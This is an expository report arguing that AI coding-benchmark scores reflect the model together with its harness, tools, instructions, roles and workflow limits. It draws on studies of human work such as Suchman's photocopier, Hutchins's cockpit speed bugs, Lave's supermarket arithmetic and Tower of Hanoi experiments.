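# How tools, materials, roles and workflow rules shape AI benchmark scores: the case from situated action and distributed cognition

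## What a benchmark supplies besides the questions

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring attempts at them. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, buyers use them to compare products, and companies such as OpenAI consider them when judging whether a model is safe to deploy. A score usually appears as one percentage next to one model's name.

A benchmark score depends on more than the model. Before a model can attempt a programming task, evaluators have to give it the code, a way to run commands, a description of the job and a rule for when the attempt ends. Evaluators make these choices differently, which raises the question of whether a score describes the model alone or the model together with its surroundings. Researchers working on two theories of human work, situated action and distributed cognition, asked much the same question about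 people in the 1980s and 1990s.

### Model, harness and system

The model is the trained network, which takes text in and puts text out. On its own it cannot open a file or run a program, and it keeps no record of what it did a moment ago. The harness, which many sources call a "scaffold", is the software that makes up for this. It assembles the text that the model reads, offers the model a list of tools, carries out whatever action the model writes down, adds the result to the next input and ends the run. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the model retains from one step to the next only what the harness puts back into its input.

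A model together with a particular harness is a system. The more common word is "agent", and it has two meanings that are easy to run together. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, first define an agent by what it does: it perceives its surroundings, keeps track of where things stand, decides, acts and adjusts to the results. They then define it by how engineers build it, as a model plus a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, draws the consequence for testing, which is that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model working together. (The guide also speaks of an "evaluation harness", a separate program that launches the runs and grades them. "Harness" on its own does not include it here.)

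### One run of a coding benchmark

For *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), Deng, Da and colleagues assembled 1,865 programming problems from 41 real software projects. They searched each project's history for pairs of consecutive versions where the later version resolved an issue, and they kept the tests that came with the change. The model starts from the earlier version and has to make the change again.

The rest of this report uses one of these problems as its standard example. It concerns Open Library, the Internet Archive's effort to give every published book its own web page. BookWorm, a component of the site, fills gaps in book records using data from Amazon and ISBNdb, and the task is to add Google Books as a fallback source.

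The run begins with the task text, which has three parts. The first is a problem statement, written like a request on the code-sharing site GitHub, that explains what is missing and why it matters. The second is a list of eight requirements. One requires the program to log a warning and store nothing if Google Books returns more than one result for a book number. Another gives the address pattern of an internal server, which the model could not get any other way. The third part is the interface, a list of the functions and classes that the finished code must contain, with their names, file locations, inputs and outputs.

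The benchmark supplies all this detail because its tests call functions by name, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. When Deng and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 only the problem statement, its score dropped from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid but different solutions, so much of it may reflect the grading rather than the quality of the code.

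Along with the text, the model gets the repository, which holds the project's complete code. The repository is inside a container, an isolated computing environment where engineers have already installed everything the code needs to run. The harness is an open-source program called SWE-agent, and its tools include a shell for typing commands to the computer, a file editor and a command for submitting the finished work. The model might start by searching for every file that mentions ISBNdb. The harness runs the search and returns the list, and the model then sends a command to open one of the files. Each such exchange is a turn, and a run can last at most 50 turns.

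The model cannot ask anybody what they meant, because none of the listed tools sends a message to a person. Other harnesses state the ban explicitly. OpenHands' *Evaluation Harness* shows a function that responds when a model writes a message instead of a command during a run of the older benchmark SWE-bench. It sends back a fixed reply telling the model to carry on, with the line "YOU SHOULD NEVER ASK FOR HUMAN HELP". A volunteer working on Open Library could ask. Deng and colleagues observe that solving such problems usually takes long exchanges among users, contributors and the people who maintain the code. In their list of requirements, they tried to write down the useful part of those exchanges beforehand.

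When the run ends, the evaluator applies the model's changes to the code and runs tests that the model has not seen. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the new feature works. Pass-to-pass tests check that everything else still works. A task counts as resolved only if all of them pass; there is no partial credit. The score is the share of tasks resolved:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

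Here $N$ is the number of tasks and $r_i$ is 1 if the model resolved task $i$ and 0 otherwise. On the 731 public tasks, Deng and colleagues report 43.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about 319 tasks. The model gets one attempt at each task, which evaluators call pass@1. Model output varies between runs, so a rerun of the unchanged system on the same tasks will resolve a somewhat different set.

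OpenAI's audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reports that scores on this benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The audit also estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. In some of the broken tasks, the hidden tests enforce details that the instructions never mention and that a reader could not reasonably infer, so failing them reflects a flaw in the instructions and provides little or no evidence about the model.

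### Five kinds of supplied condition

Everything in the Open Library run except the model is a supplied condition. The items fall into five kinds.

| Supplied condition | What it covers | In the Open Library run |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The actions that the harness makes available | Shell, file editor, submit command |
| Materials | Files, documents, data, computing resources and time | The repository, the installed software, the container |
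| Instructions | Text that tells the model what to do and how | Problem statement, eight requirements, interface, SWE-agent's default prompt |
| Roles | Parts in the task held by the model, a person or another program | The model as sole worker, the test suite as checker, nobody as asker or adviser |
| Workflow constraints | Rules on how the work may proceed | 50 turns, one submission, no questions |

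These categories overlap somewhat. A ban on questions is a workflow constraint, but it also leaves the requester with no role beyond the written request. The conditions also come from different sources. The harness supplies the tools and the default prompt, while the benchmark supplies the repository and the requirements, so switching harnesses changes only some of the conditions the model works under.

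Programming does not require any of these settings. Deng and colleagues chose the 50-turn limit; AISBench's *SWE-Bench Pro User Guide*, written for a different evaluation tool, starts users off with 250 steps on the same benchmark. Giving the model no one to ask is also a choice. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) takes 25 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 50 from two similar benchmarks, and has a language model play a user who introduces the work over several turns. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of much longer programming jobs, gives the model feedback while it works and limits each task by clock time.

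A benchmark's conditions can also include a spending limit. Deng and colleagues report 42.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 in their main results, and 17.6% in another set of runs with the same 50 turns and a cost limit of two dollars. They do not present this as a controlled comparison, and other settings may have differed, so the cost limit may not explain the whole gap. The cost-limited runs do show how a model can fail without getting the programming wrong. Of GPT-5's 541 failures, 394 ended with nothing submitted, which scores zero just as a bad solution does. The language model that Deng and colleagues used to classify failures attributed 380 of those 394 to misuse of the tools.

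### Three readings of one score

If a table lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 43.6%, a reader can take the score as a fact about the model, a fact about the system, or a forecast of how the model would do in real work. Each reading needs different evidence, but people switch between them without noticing.

The system reading requires the fewest assumptions. It is the claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in SWE-agent with 50 turns and the full task text, resolved 43.6% of these problems. Apart from chance variation and faulty tests, this claim is hard to dispute, but it is of limited use to someone who uses a different harness.

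Most people want the model reading of a ranking, which requires some assurance that the surroundings did not produce the order. One common safeguard is to give every model the same surroundings. On the "Bash Only" leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, an earlier set of 500 tasks, every model works in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a shell and little else. The full leaderboard admits systems of any design. Using one harness makes the comparison fairer, but the harness still affects the scores. The leaderboard's maintainers warn that scores from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable, because version 1 extracts commands from the model's written reply and version 2 receives them through a tool-calling format. A shared harness can also suit one model better than another.

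Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro under one harness and 55.4% under another. But Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that changing the harness altered about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one.

Reading a benchmark score as a measure of real work goes furthest beyond the data. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, asked whether a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified means that a model can resolve 60% of real issues in open-source software. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. After METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, they would still have rejected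 roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. METR made the adjustment because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted. Some of the rejected AI-written changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written by the project's standards. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the proportion may differ for current models.

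The models had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments from a reviewer and tries again. The maintainers' verdict therefore also reflects a workflow rule, the limit of one attempt, and a missing role, the reviewer. METR does not conclude that the models were worse than their scores, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes more generally that automated tests in controlled settings often overestimate how useful AI systems are in practice.

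Zhang and colleagues also find three readings of a benchmark score, though they divide them differently. People treat the score as a property of the model when they compare models, of the benchmark when they track the field's progress, and of the agent when they decide what to deploy. They argue that only the agent reading is well defined. This strong claim does not follow merely from the fact that every score involves a harness. If scores changed little between harnesses, or if changing the harness raised or lowered all the models' scores together, the ranking could still reflect the models themselves.

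### The question from the study of human work

Situated action, a view the anthropologist Lucy Suchman set out in 1987, holds that people work out what to do in the circumstances they meet, using plans as one resource among others. On this view, written instructions account for only part of what a person manages to do. Distributed cognition, which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed in the 1990s, holds that people and their instruments can remember and compute as one system, and that researchers should study these abilities at that level. In ship navigation, for example, the unit of analysis (the thing credited with an ability) is the navigation team with its charts and instruments rather than any one sailor.

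Applied to benchmarks, the two theories raise the questions of what the 43.6% score should be attributed to and whether it would hold if the tools, materials, instructions, roles or workflow constraints changed. Both theories are about people, so extending them from a navigation team to a language model in a container requires an argument. This report starts with observations of people at work and laboratory experiments on people, then gives the argument that connects them to AI. It then covers experiments on harnesses, on single tools, materials and instructions, and on the division of labour, followed by observations of AI systems in real work and statistical analyses of which conclusions hold when conditions change.

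## Observations of people at work: the photocopier, the cockpit and the supermarket

### The photocopier

Users of the photocopier that Suchman (1985) studied in *Plans and Situated Actions* complained that it was "too complicated". This puzzled the designers, because even a complex photocopier is a fairly simple machine. Suchman, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, spent about 20 hours in offices watching people use it for the first time. They were visibly confused, but so was she, and she could not tell from her notes what was going wrong. She switched to video for the main study, which became a book in 1987.

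The copier in this study had an "expert help system", a program that displayed instructions on a screen one step at a time. Its designers wanted people to be able to use the machine with no introduction. Suchman chose copying jobs that had troubled new users in offices, gave them to people who had never used the system, and left them alone with it. She encouraged them to work in pairs, because two people sharing a simple job tell each other what they think is happening, and a researcher can hear this on the film.

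The program began with questions about the job, such as whether the original was bound. It used the answers to select a stored plan, which it then treated as a description of what the user was doing. It tracked progress through the user's selections on the screen and through sensors that detected a few physical changes, such as a cover closing or paper entering a tray. It had no access to what users said, where they looked or what was on their pages.

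For copying a page from a bound book, the plan had six steps:

1. Set the control panel.
2. Tell the user to raise the document handler.
3. Tell the user to place the book on the glass and close the document cover.
4. Get the copier ready.
5. Tell the user to press Start.
6. Finish printing.

The program worked through this list from the end. If step 6 was unfinished, it checked what that step required, traced any unmet requirement back to the earlier step that would satisfy it, and displayed the instruction for that step. This saved people from reading instructions they had already followed. One pair noticed that their page was too large, went back to the beginning and asked for a reduced copy. The book was still on the glass under a closed cover, and the program skipped straight to Start. It had no record of the pair's first attempt and no sensor for the book, but this time the closed cover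 was enough for it to select the right instruction.

The same pair later ran into the limits of this method. To make two-sided copies of a bound document, users first had to produce a loose master copy, page by page, and then feed the loose pages through the machine. The pair had made their master copy, found the pages of the final copies in the wrong order, and started again. They still thought of the job as copying a bound document, so they didn't change their answer that the document was bound, and the program displayed instructions to copy the book from the beginning. They tried opening and closing a cover on the machine so that the step would register as done. Suchman points out that this would have worked if they had picked the right cover. In the end, with one of them saying "Not anymore", they changed their answer to the question of whether the document was bound.

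The way the screens changed caused a worse problem. One screen could hold several instructions, and the program showed the next screen when the sensors registered the effect of the last instruction. Users took the new screen to mean that they had done everything on the old one correctly, including steps that no sensor had checked. Suchman describes one such case, which she calls a garden path, in which two people wanted four copies of a loose three-page document. The copier took all the pages at once, but they loaded only the first, as they would have on earlier machines, which took one page at a time. They apparently had not read the instruction to load them all.

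Her transcripts divide events like these into four columns. The table gives a shortened version of this case.

| User's actions that the machine could not detect | User's actions that the machine detected | What the machine did or displayed | Reason in the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps back two more pages | Puts a page in the document handler | Instruction to press Start | The originals are loaded |
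| Looks for the Start button | Selects Start | Four copies; a message that the copies are made; instruction to remove the originals | The job is complete |
| Asks if it made four of the first page, looks at the screen, says "Okay" | Removes the page | Instruction to remove the copies | The originals are out |
| Asks if it is time to put the next page in | Puts a page in the document handler | Instruction to remove the originals | There is a page in the handler |

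The two middle columns show everything that was available to both the users and the program, and until the last row they describe a job going well. The misunderstanding appears only in the left column, when a user asks aloud, "So it made four of the first?" Anyone who knew the machine and heard that question could have corrected the user. By the last row the job had stopped, because the user expected a copy of page two and the program could not continue until the handler was empty.

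The opposite error also occurred when two people who wanted five copies of a bound document got only one. It was the master copy they needed for the next stage, but they concluded that something had failed. Since nothing had, the program displayed the next step without explanation. Other users, told to slide the document cover to the left, closed the whole unit that contained it. That undid an earlier step, so the program again displayed the instruction to open the unit, which they took for progress. One of them did have doubts: "I didn't slide anything firmly to the left, I just banged it down". Suchman attributes the mistake to habits from conversation, where a reply normally moves the exchange forward, so the users had no reason to suspect that a correct-looking response had sent them backwards.

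### Plans, maps and shopping lists

The designers had assumed that a person who follows instructions is carrying out the plan behind them. Suchman thinks this misdescribes how plans relate to action, and researchers have since tested her claim on coding agents. She accepts that people plan, but compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can see it. The map is useful only if the traveller can match it to the surroundings, and the map alone doesn't show how the traveller does that.

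The instruction to load all the originals suited any user with any document because each user could look at the pages in hand and decide what "all" covered. The program could not check this, so it treated one page as the complete set.

Suchman takes a second comparison from the philosopher John Searle, who credits it to Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes to the supermarket with a list of beans, butter, bacon and bread. The list gives the intended result of the shopping but not how to find things, which aisles to take in what order or how to choose between brands, so a researcher cannot learn how people shop by studying lists. Suchman adds that if a description of someone's shopping looked just like the list, the researcher should suspect the description.

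The eight requirements in the Open Library task are a list in this sense. They state what the finished code must do, but the model has to find the relevant files and decide what to change. Someone who sees only the requirements and the test results doesn't know how the model did this, just as someone who sees only a shopping list and the groceries doesn't know how the shopper chose them.

Everyone in Suchman's study was new to the machine, and she chose the jobs because they caused trouble, so the films cannot show how often such trouble arose in ordinary offices. She calls her method "a sort of uncontrolled experimentation". She set the tasks but did not sort people's actions into categories fixed in advance, or vary one feature of the machine while holding the others constant. She thought it was too early to do either, because a researcher who sets up a controlled experiment has already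 decided which circumstances matter. Some of the trouble was also specific to this machine's design, and she accepts that a check for more than one page could have caught the garden path. But an observer did not need such a check, because the user had said what she was doing.

### The cockpit

In the photocopier study, the equipment hindered the people using it. Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), studied a task that crews almost always get right and asked how much of their success was due to the pilots.

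Airliner wings are shaped for fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew extends the slats and flaps, movable surfaces on the front and back edges of the wing, in several stages. Each stage has a minimum safe speed. Below it the wing comes too close to a stall, a sudden loss of lift that is very dangerous near the ground. The crew cannot extend everything early, because high speeds put too much load on the flaps. They have to match each setting to the right speed as the aircraft slows, and those speeds depend on the aircraft's weight that day.

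Two pilots share the work. The "pilot flying" controls the aircraft, while the "pilot not flying" talks to air traffic control, reads the checklists and operates the other systems. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is time to spare, the pilot not flying looks up the speeds. In Hutchins's example, the aircraft is an MD-80, a mid-sized jet, and the fuel panel shows a total weight of 121,600 pounds. The cockpit has a booklet of cards, usually one for every 2,000 pounds of aircraft weight. The pilot not flying turns to the card for 122,000 pounds and puts it where both pilots can see it.

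The pilots don't have to calculate the speeds, because the card lists them with the weight. The minimum speed is 227 knots with the flaps and slats retracted, 177 with the slats out, and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees. The landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees is 128. The pilot not flying reads the speeds aloud and the pilot flying repeats them. Each pilot's airspeed dial has four small sliding markers on its rim, called speed bugs, which the pilot sets to those speeds.

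The pilots use the bugs some minutes later, as the aircraft slows and the needle on the dial moves down towards the bug at 227. When the needle gets close, the pilot flying says "Flaps 0", the name of the first setting. The pilot not flying checks the speed and moves a handle to the matching label, and the slats extend. At that moment the pilots need to remember what each bug stands for, but neither has to recall the number 227 or read it off the scale.

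On the final approach the pilots use a fifth marker, the orange "salmon bug", which shows the target speed. The pilot not flying has to speak up whenever the aircraft is more than five knots off the target. Hutchins describes a way to check this that is easier than subtracting one number from another. The base of the salmon bug is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points at any part of it, the speed is within five knots of the target. An engineer who had specified a similar instrument for two Boeing airliners told him that the width had a different purpose, which was to make the marker easy to find without covering more than one large tick on the scale. The spoken warning also helps the pilot flying, who has a great deal to look at by then and can take in the speed by ear.

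### Why the bugs are not a memory aid

Hutchins argues that speed bugs, commonly called a memory aid, do not improve the pilots' own ability to remember numbers. He imagines the same cockpit without the bugs, where the pilots would have to remember the speeds and which setting goes with each, read the needle against the scale and compare the numbers. With the bugs in place, they look at how close a needle is to a marker. The aircraft ends up in the same configuration at the same speeds, but the pilots do a different kind of mental work. Hutchins writes that "the memory function is now a property of a larger system".

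He calls this larger arrangement a functional system, a term he takes from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria. It is a set of parts, some inside people's heads and some outside, that together carry out a constant task. People can replace some of the parts and still do the task in a new way. On this view, a test of the pilots' recall would leave out most of what keeps the aircraft at a safe speed, including the backups. The speeds are on the card, on two separate dials and, to some unknown extent, in two people's memories, and before landing the pilots have to compare both dials with each other and with the card.

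The division of labour adds another check. One pilot calls for the flaps and the other moves the handle. Hutchins thinks this is probably so that the pilot flying can keep both hands on the controls, but it also means that a second person looks at the speed before the flaps move. If an airline changed this rule, the crew's chance of catching an error would change, even with the same pilots and instruments.

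Philosophers dispute whether a cockpit can literally remember anything. Their dispute doesn't affect the more modest claim that the bugs and the card change what the pilots have to do.

That claim has reasonable support, though readers have to take some of it on trust. Hutchins's account is stylised. He built it from a major airline's operations manual, his own experience as a pilot, recordings of crews in simulators, and more than 100 flights that he observed from cockpits over six years. He left out extended examples from real flights because he saw no way to make them clear to non-pilots without obscuring them in technical detail. His readers cannot check his interpretation against transcripts, as Suchman's readers can. He also never saw a crew omit the approach speeds, so he had little failure to study. The cockpit without bugs is a thought experiment, so the study does not estimate how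 many more errors such a crew would make.

### The supermarket

In her Adult Math Project at the University of California, Irvine, the anthropologist Jean Lave compared how the same people did arithmetic in different places. The supermarket part, which relied heavily on fieldwork by Michael Murtaugh, followed 25 experienced shoppers in Orange County, California. They were between 21 and 80 years old, 22 were women, and their schooling ranged from eighth grade to a master's degree. The researchers interviewed them, went with them on a major shopping trip and gave them a long written test of whole numbers, decimals and fractions.

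Lave (1982), in *Arithmetic Procedures In Everyday Situations*, reports that the shoppers got 59% of the test problems right on average and made no errors in the supermarket. Some of the test problems, she says, had the same arithmetic properties as problems they had solved in the store. In January 1983 The Christian Science Monitor gave the supermarket figure as 98%, which barely changes the gap.

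People with more schooling scored higher on tests, but according to Lave they did not calculate more often in the supermarket. The Christian Science Monitor reported that schooling was also unrelated to accuracy there. The finding about accuracy is weaker than it seems, because if nearly everyone is right nearly all the time, there is almost no variation for schooling to explain.

The observations also show how the shoppers came to be so accurate. In a partial analysis of 13 shoppers who bought 450 items, Lave found that they used arithmetic in choosing only 79 of the items. They made 162 calculations in all, or about two for each of those 79. They calculated late, when they were down to two or three products, and often did so to justify a choice they had nearly made.

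One shopper, a 43-year-old mother of four, compared two bags of spaghetti. The large bag held three pounds for $1.79, and she took the small one to be a pound for 59 cents. That makes both about 60 cents a pound, so she concluded that the large bag saved nothing. Then she looked at the small bag again and saw that it held only 12 ounces. "No, it's a savings", she said, and she was right. A few moments earlier, she had compared prices for another product in her head by converting ounces to pounds and rounding $1.12 and $1.98 to one dollar and two dollars.

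The shopper's first answer about the spaghetti was wrong. Lave says that shoppers usually corrected themselves in this way, and that "error-free" describes their final answers. They had the packets in front of them, could try as often as they liked, and could swap awkward numbers for easier ones as long as they could still tell which product to buy. In a benchmark, the packets would count as materials, and the freedom to try again would count as a workflow constraint, or the absence of one.

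### Were the two tasks comparable?

Lave (1988) turned the project into a book, *Cognition in Practice*. Its opening chapter, which appeared in French as *Psychologie et anthropologie* (1999), describes a project of 35 people and covers shopping, cooking on a diet and managing household money. An example in the chapter shows how hard the comparison is. In a school problem, Becca has four apples and Maritza has five, and the pupil has to find the total. A shopper filling a bag with apples had three or four left at home, four children to feed, little room in the fridge and a liking for an apple at midday. She was working out what the problem was while she solved it, and Lave writes that 9, 13 and 21 were all possible answers for her.

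*Cognition as Situational Inquiry* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2015) highlights Lave's interpretation of this difference. An experimenter writes a test's problems beforehand, and a person who declines to solve one fails it, whereas something in a shop becomes a problem only when the shopper treats it as one. Lave argues from this that laboratory psychologists mistake a peculiar, school-like activity for thinking in general.

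The same point gives a reason to question her percentages. A shopper who finds a price comparison too awkward can drop it and buy the usual brand, and this isn't counted as an error. The supermarket figure therefore covers only problems that shoppers chose and did not abandon, whereas someone else chose the problems behind the 59%. This selection could explain some of the gap, even if the shoppers were no better at arithmetic in the store.

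Matching some of the problems only partly helps, because two problems can contain the same numbers and still require different things. *Comparative Cognitive Research*, from the psychologist Michael Cole's group, traces this difficulty to the lack of an accepted procedure in the social sciences for deciding whether two mental tasks are similar. *School mathematics and its everyday other?* (Greiffenhagen and Sharrock, 2008) returns to Lave's book and credits such studies with correcting outdated ideas about rationality and teaching, but questions the theoretical conclusions that researchers have drawn from the observations.

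In later research in India, the researchers set the problems themselves, which removed one of these weaknesses. The Hechinger Report describes how field staff working for the economist Esther Duflo posed as customers and bought unusual quantities from more than 1,400 child street sellers in Delhi and Kolkata. An order might be 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15, which comes to 37 rupees. Most of the children gave the correct price, but they could not apply the skill to formal mathematics. Pupils of the same age who were good at school mathematics could not calculate nearly as well as the sellers.

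A child who is asked for a price cannot easily drop the question, so the sellers' accuracy is harder to explain by selection. *The Untapped Math Skills of Working Children in India* also rules out memorised prices, help from other people and calculation aids as explanations for the children's performance. Many of the children could work out prices for goods that they did not sell, which suggests that the skill transfers to other goods as long as the problem still looks like a sale. The popular science site ZME Science reports that the researchers also tried encouragement, payment for correct answers and a market problem reworded in a style familiar from school, and that none of these changed the results much.

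These studies make it hard to argue that a written test simply measures how well somebody can do arithmetic, but they do not show that the skill is entirely specific to each setting. Lave herself rejects what she calls "extreme situational specificity" and holds that knowledge spreads between activities because the activities overlap.

### From how the work is done to how much a condition matters

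Direct observation captures details that a score omits. A researcher watching the copier users can see a single page go into the handler and hear the question that reveals the mistake. A test score for the spaghetti shopper would record whether her answer was right, but not that she found her mistake by looking at the bag a second time. Researchers can use details like these to decide which conditions are worth investigating and to identify how each might affect the result.

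These observations do not measure how much each condition affects performance. Lave found a gap of 41 percentage points between the test and the supermarket, but the two settings differed in who chose the problems, what people had in front of them, how often they could try again and what counted as an error. Her results cannot show how much of the gap came from each difference. To measure the effect of a single condition, a researcher has to give comparable people the same problem and change only that condition.

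## Laboratory experiments on people: the same problem with different materials

Lave's comparison between the supermarket and the written test was weakened because researchers had no agreed way to decide whether two tasks were the same. Psychologists who study puzzles do have one. They describe a puzzle as a set of positions, the permitted moves and a goal. If two puzzles match on all three, they are formally the same problem, even if one uses wooden disks and the other cups of coffee. An experimenter can therefore change the objects without changing the problem.

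In the classical theory of problem solving, a change of materials shouldn't matter. Kirsh (2008) explains in *Problem Solving and Situated Cognition* that, under this theory, chess is the same task whether the pieces are wood, silver or images on a screen. Anything a player does besides choosing and making moves, such as resting a finger on a piece, is considered irrelevant to solving the problem. Researchers in the situated tradition object that such actions may decide whether the player succeeds.

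### The Tower of Hanoi with oranges, rings and coffee cups

The Tower of Hanoi, which researchers have since set for language models too, usually consists of three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to get from one arrangement to another by moving disks between pegs. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, used three objects and reversed the usual order of sizes, so that larger objects go on top of smaller ones. Their version has three rules:

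1. Move only one object at a time.
2. Move an object only to a place where it will be the largest.
3. Move only the largest object in a place.

The instructions described an eccentric restaurant where a waitress has put three oranges on the middle of three plates. The customer on the left ordered the large orange, the one in the middle the medium one, and the one on the right the small one. She may use only one hand and may not put an orange on the table.

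This takes at least seven moves. The small orange cannot leave the middle plate until the other two are out of the way, and it can only go to an empty plate. The waitress needs three moves to get the large and medium oranges onto the left plate, one to take the small orange to the right, and three more to put the other two in their final places.

Eighteen students at the University of California, San Diego, played three versions of the game in varying order. In the first, they moved oranges between plates and had to remember all three rules. In the second, they moved rings between pegs. Players could lift only the top ring on a peg, and rule 2 ensured that the top ring was the largest, so they didn't have to remember rule 3. The third version used full cups of coffee. Players couldn't move a cup with another on top of it, and putting a smaller cup on a larger one would spill the coffee, so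 they had to remember only rule 1. The experimenters told players only the rules they had to remember, and players had to recite these twice without a mistake before they began.

The averages below come from *The Interaction of Internal and External Representations in a Problem Solving Task* (Zhang, 1991), an earlier report of what appears to be the same experiment.

| Version | Rules to remember | Time | Moves | Errors |
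|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges on plates | 1, 2 and 3 | 131 seconds | 19.7 | 1.4 |
| Rings on pegs | 1 and 2 | 83 seconds | 14.0 | 0.61 |
| Cups of coffee | 1 | 54 seconds | 11.4 | 0.22 |

The same students solved the same formal problem more than twice as fast with cups as with oranges. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between rings and cups could be, so the experiment doesn't show that each additional built-in rule helps. Part of the fall in errors is automatic, because nobody broke a built-in rule and students with cups had fewer other rules to break, but that doesn't explain why they also took less time and fewer moves. The instructions also became shorter as the materials changed.

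Zhang and Norman offer two explanations. Players who have to check each move against remembered rules have less memory to spare for planning. The cups may also have led players to a better strategy, getting the smallest object to its destination first. Players did this in 16 of 18 games with cups, 11 with oranges and 10 with rings.

When the experimenters asked players afterwards to state the built-in rules, few could. They had followed the rules without knowing them, much as Hutchins's pilots fly at the right speed without recalling the number. The coffee version, however, relied on something the players already knew. They could physically have put a small cup on a large one and spilled the coffee, but they followed the rule because they all understood that a waitress shouldn't spill coffee.

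Two further experiments, with 24 students each, changed the number of rules. One version of the game added a fourth rule, that the smallest and largest objects may not share a place unless the medium one is there too. When players had to memorise every rule, the three-rule game was harder than the four-rule game, and Zhang reports times of 21.5 and 18.5 seconds for each move that the shortest solution requires. When the objects enforced every rule except the first, the four-rule game was harder, at 12.5 seconds against 9.0. So the materials may affect which of two problems is harder. The evidence for this reversal is mixed, because the difference in time when players memorised the rules could be chance, although players of the three-rule game did make reliably more unnecessary moves.

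Objects can also affect performance without ruling anything out. In another experiment, 36 people memorised all three rules and played games with the same formal structure on different equipment. Those who moved objects from place to place were faster and made fewer errors than those who turned three-sided blocks to show a different colour or a circle of a different size.

### Turning the piece on the screen

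In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall down a screen one at a time, and the player turns and shifts each piece to fill gaps in the pile below. A single keypress turns the piece 90 degrees. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) recorded the timing of every keypress and found that players turned pieces more often than they needed to.

A piece with four distinct orientations needs zero, one, two or three turns if the player decides where it should go before turning it. If these are equally likely, the average is 1.5. Players averaged more turns than this reasoning predicts for every shape, and they sometimes pressed the rotation key within a tenth of a second, before the whole piece was on the screen. Kirsh and Maglio think it unlikely that players were starting on a guess and then correcting it, because a player who turns a piece too far needs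 up to three more turns to recover, and even experts made the extra turns.

They argue instead that players turn pieces to help themselves think. A keypress can turn a piece in about 100 milliseconds, whereas they estimate that turning it mentally takes 800 to 1,200. The estimate comes from a pilot test in which three players judged whether two pieces at different angles were the same. The players' reaction times also included looking at the pieces and pressing a button, so the estimate probably overstates how long mental rotation alone takes.

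Kirsh and Maglio call an action pragmatic if its main purpose is to bring the player physically closer to the goal. They call it epistemic if its main purpose is to make thinking easier, by reducing what the player has to remember, the number of mental steps or the chance of a mistake. One keypress can do both, which often makes it hard to classify. Maglio, Wenger and Copeland, in *The Benefits of Epistemic Action Outweigh the Costs*, discuss another way extra turns might help, by priming the player's memory.

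In the clearest example of an epistemic action, players moved a piece to the side wall and back before dropping it. They made this check before about 1% of drops, when the column was hard to judge by eye. It takes the piece away from its destination, but it lets the player count columns from the wall. Intermediate players normally dropped a piece from about 13 squares up, but from about 19 after the check.

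If the game limited keypresses, each such check would leave the player fewer for other moves. Coding benchmarks have a similar limit. In the Open Library task, searching for every file that mentions ISBNdb uses one of the 50 turns without changing any code. Kirsh and Maglio did not test a keypress limit or a version of the game without the rotate key, so they did not measure how much the extra actions improved anyone's score.

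### Adding up with number tokens

Guthrie (2016), in *Thinking through Actions with Things*, a doctoral thesis at Kingston University in London, measured how being able to move objects affected people's performance. In her first arithmetic experiment, 91 students added up sets of 7 or 11 single-digit numbers scattered over a page, once with their hands flat on the table and once with the numbers on wooden tokens that they could move. With the tokens, they got more sums right but took slightly longer. Their errors were smaller on the 11-number sums and hardly changed in size on the 7-number sums.

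A second experiment, with 60 people and only 11-number sums, added two conditions: pointing at the numbers, and using a pen on the page. Each person did five sums in each condition.

| Condition | Sums correct | Spread between people (standard deviation) | Average distance from the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands flat on the table | 60% | 30 points | 2.64 |
| Pointing | 66% | 26 points | 1.90 |
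| Pen and paper | 69% | 23 points | 1.61 |
| Movable tokens | 69% | 22 points | 1.41 |

People took about 26 or 27 seconds per sum in every condition, so they did not buy the extra accuracy with time.

Guthrie filmed some of the participants and describes how one of them, a 21-year-old student, changed his method to suit the materials. He slid the tokens into groups that made ten, such as 2 and 8 or 7 and 3, and then merged the groups. With a pen, he crossed out numbers and copied subtotals to the bottom of the page, and his answer to one sum was off by four. When he could only point, he kept his place in one sum by pressing his fingers onto nine of the numbers, but his hands hid the other two, a 5 and a 7. When he lifted his hands, he added a 4 that he had already counted and missed the 5. Even with the tokens, he once overlooked a whole group of ten.

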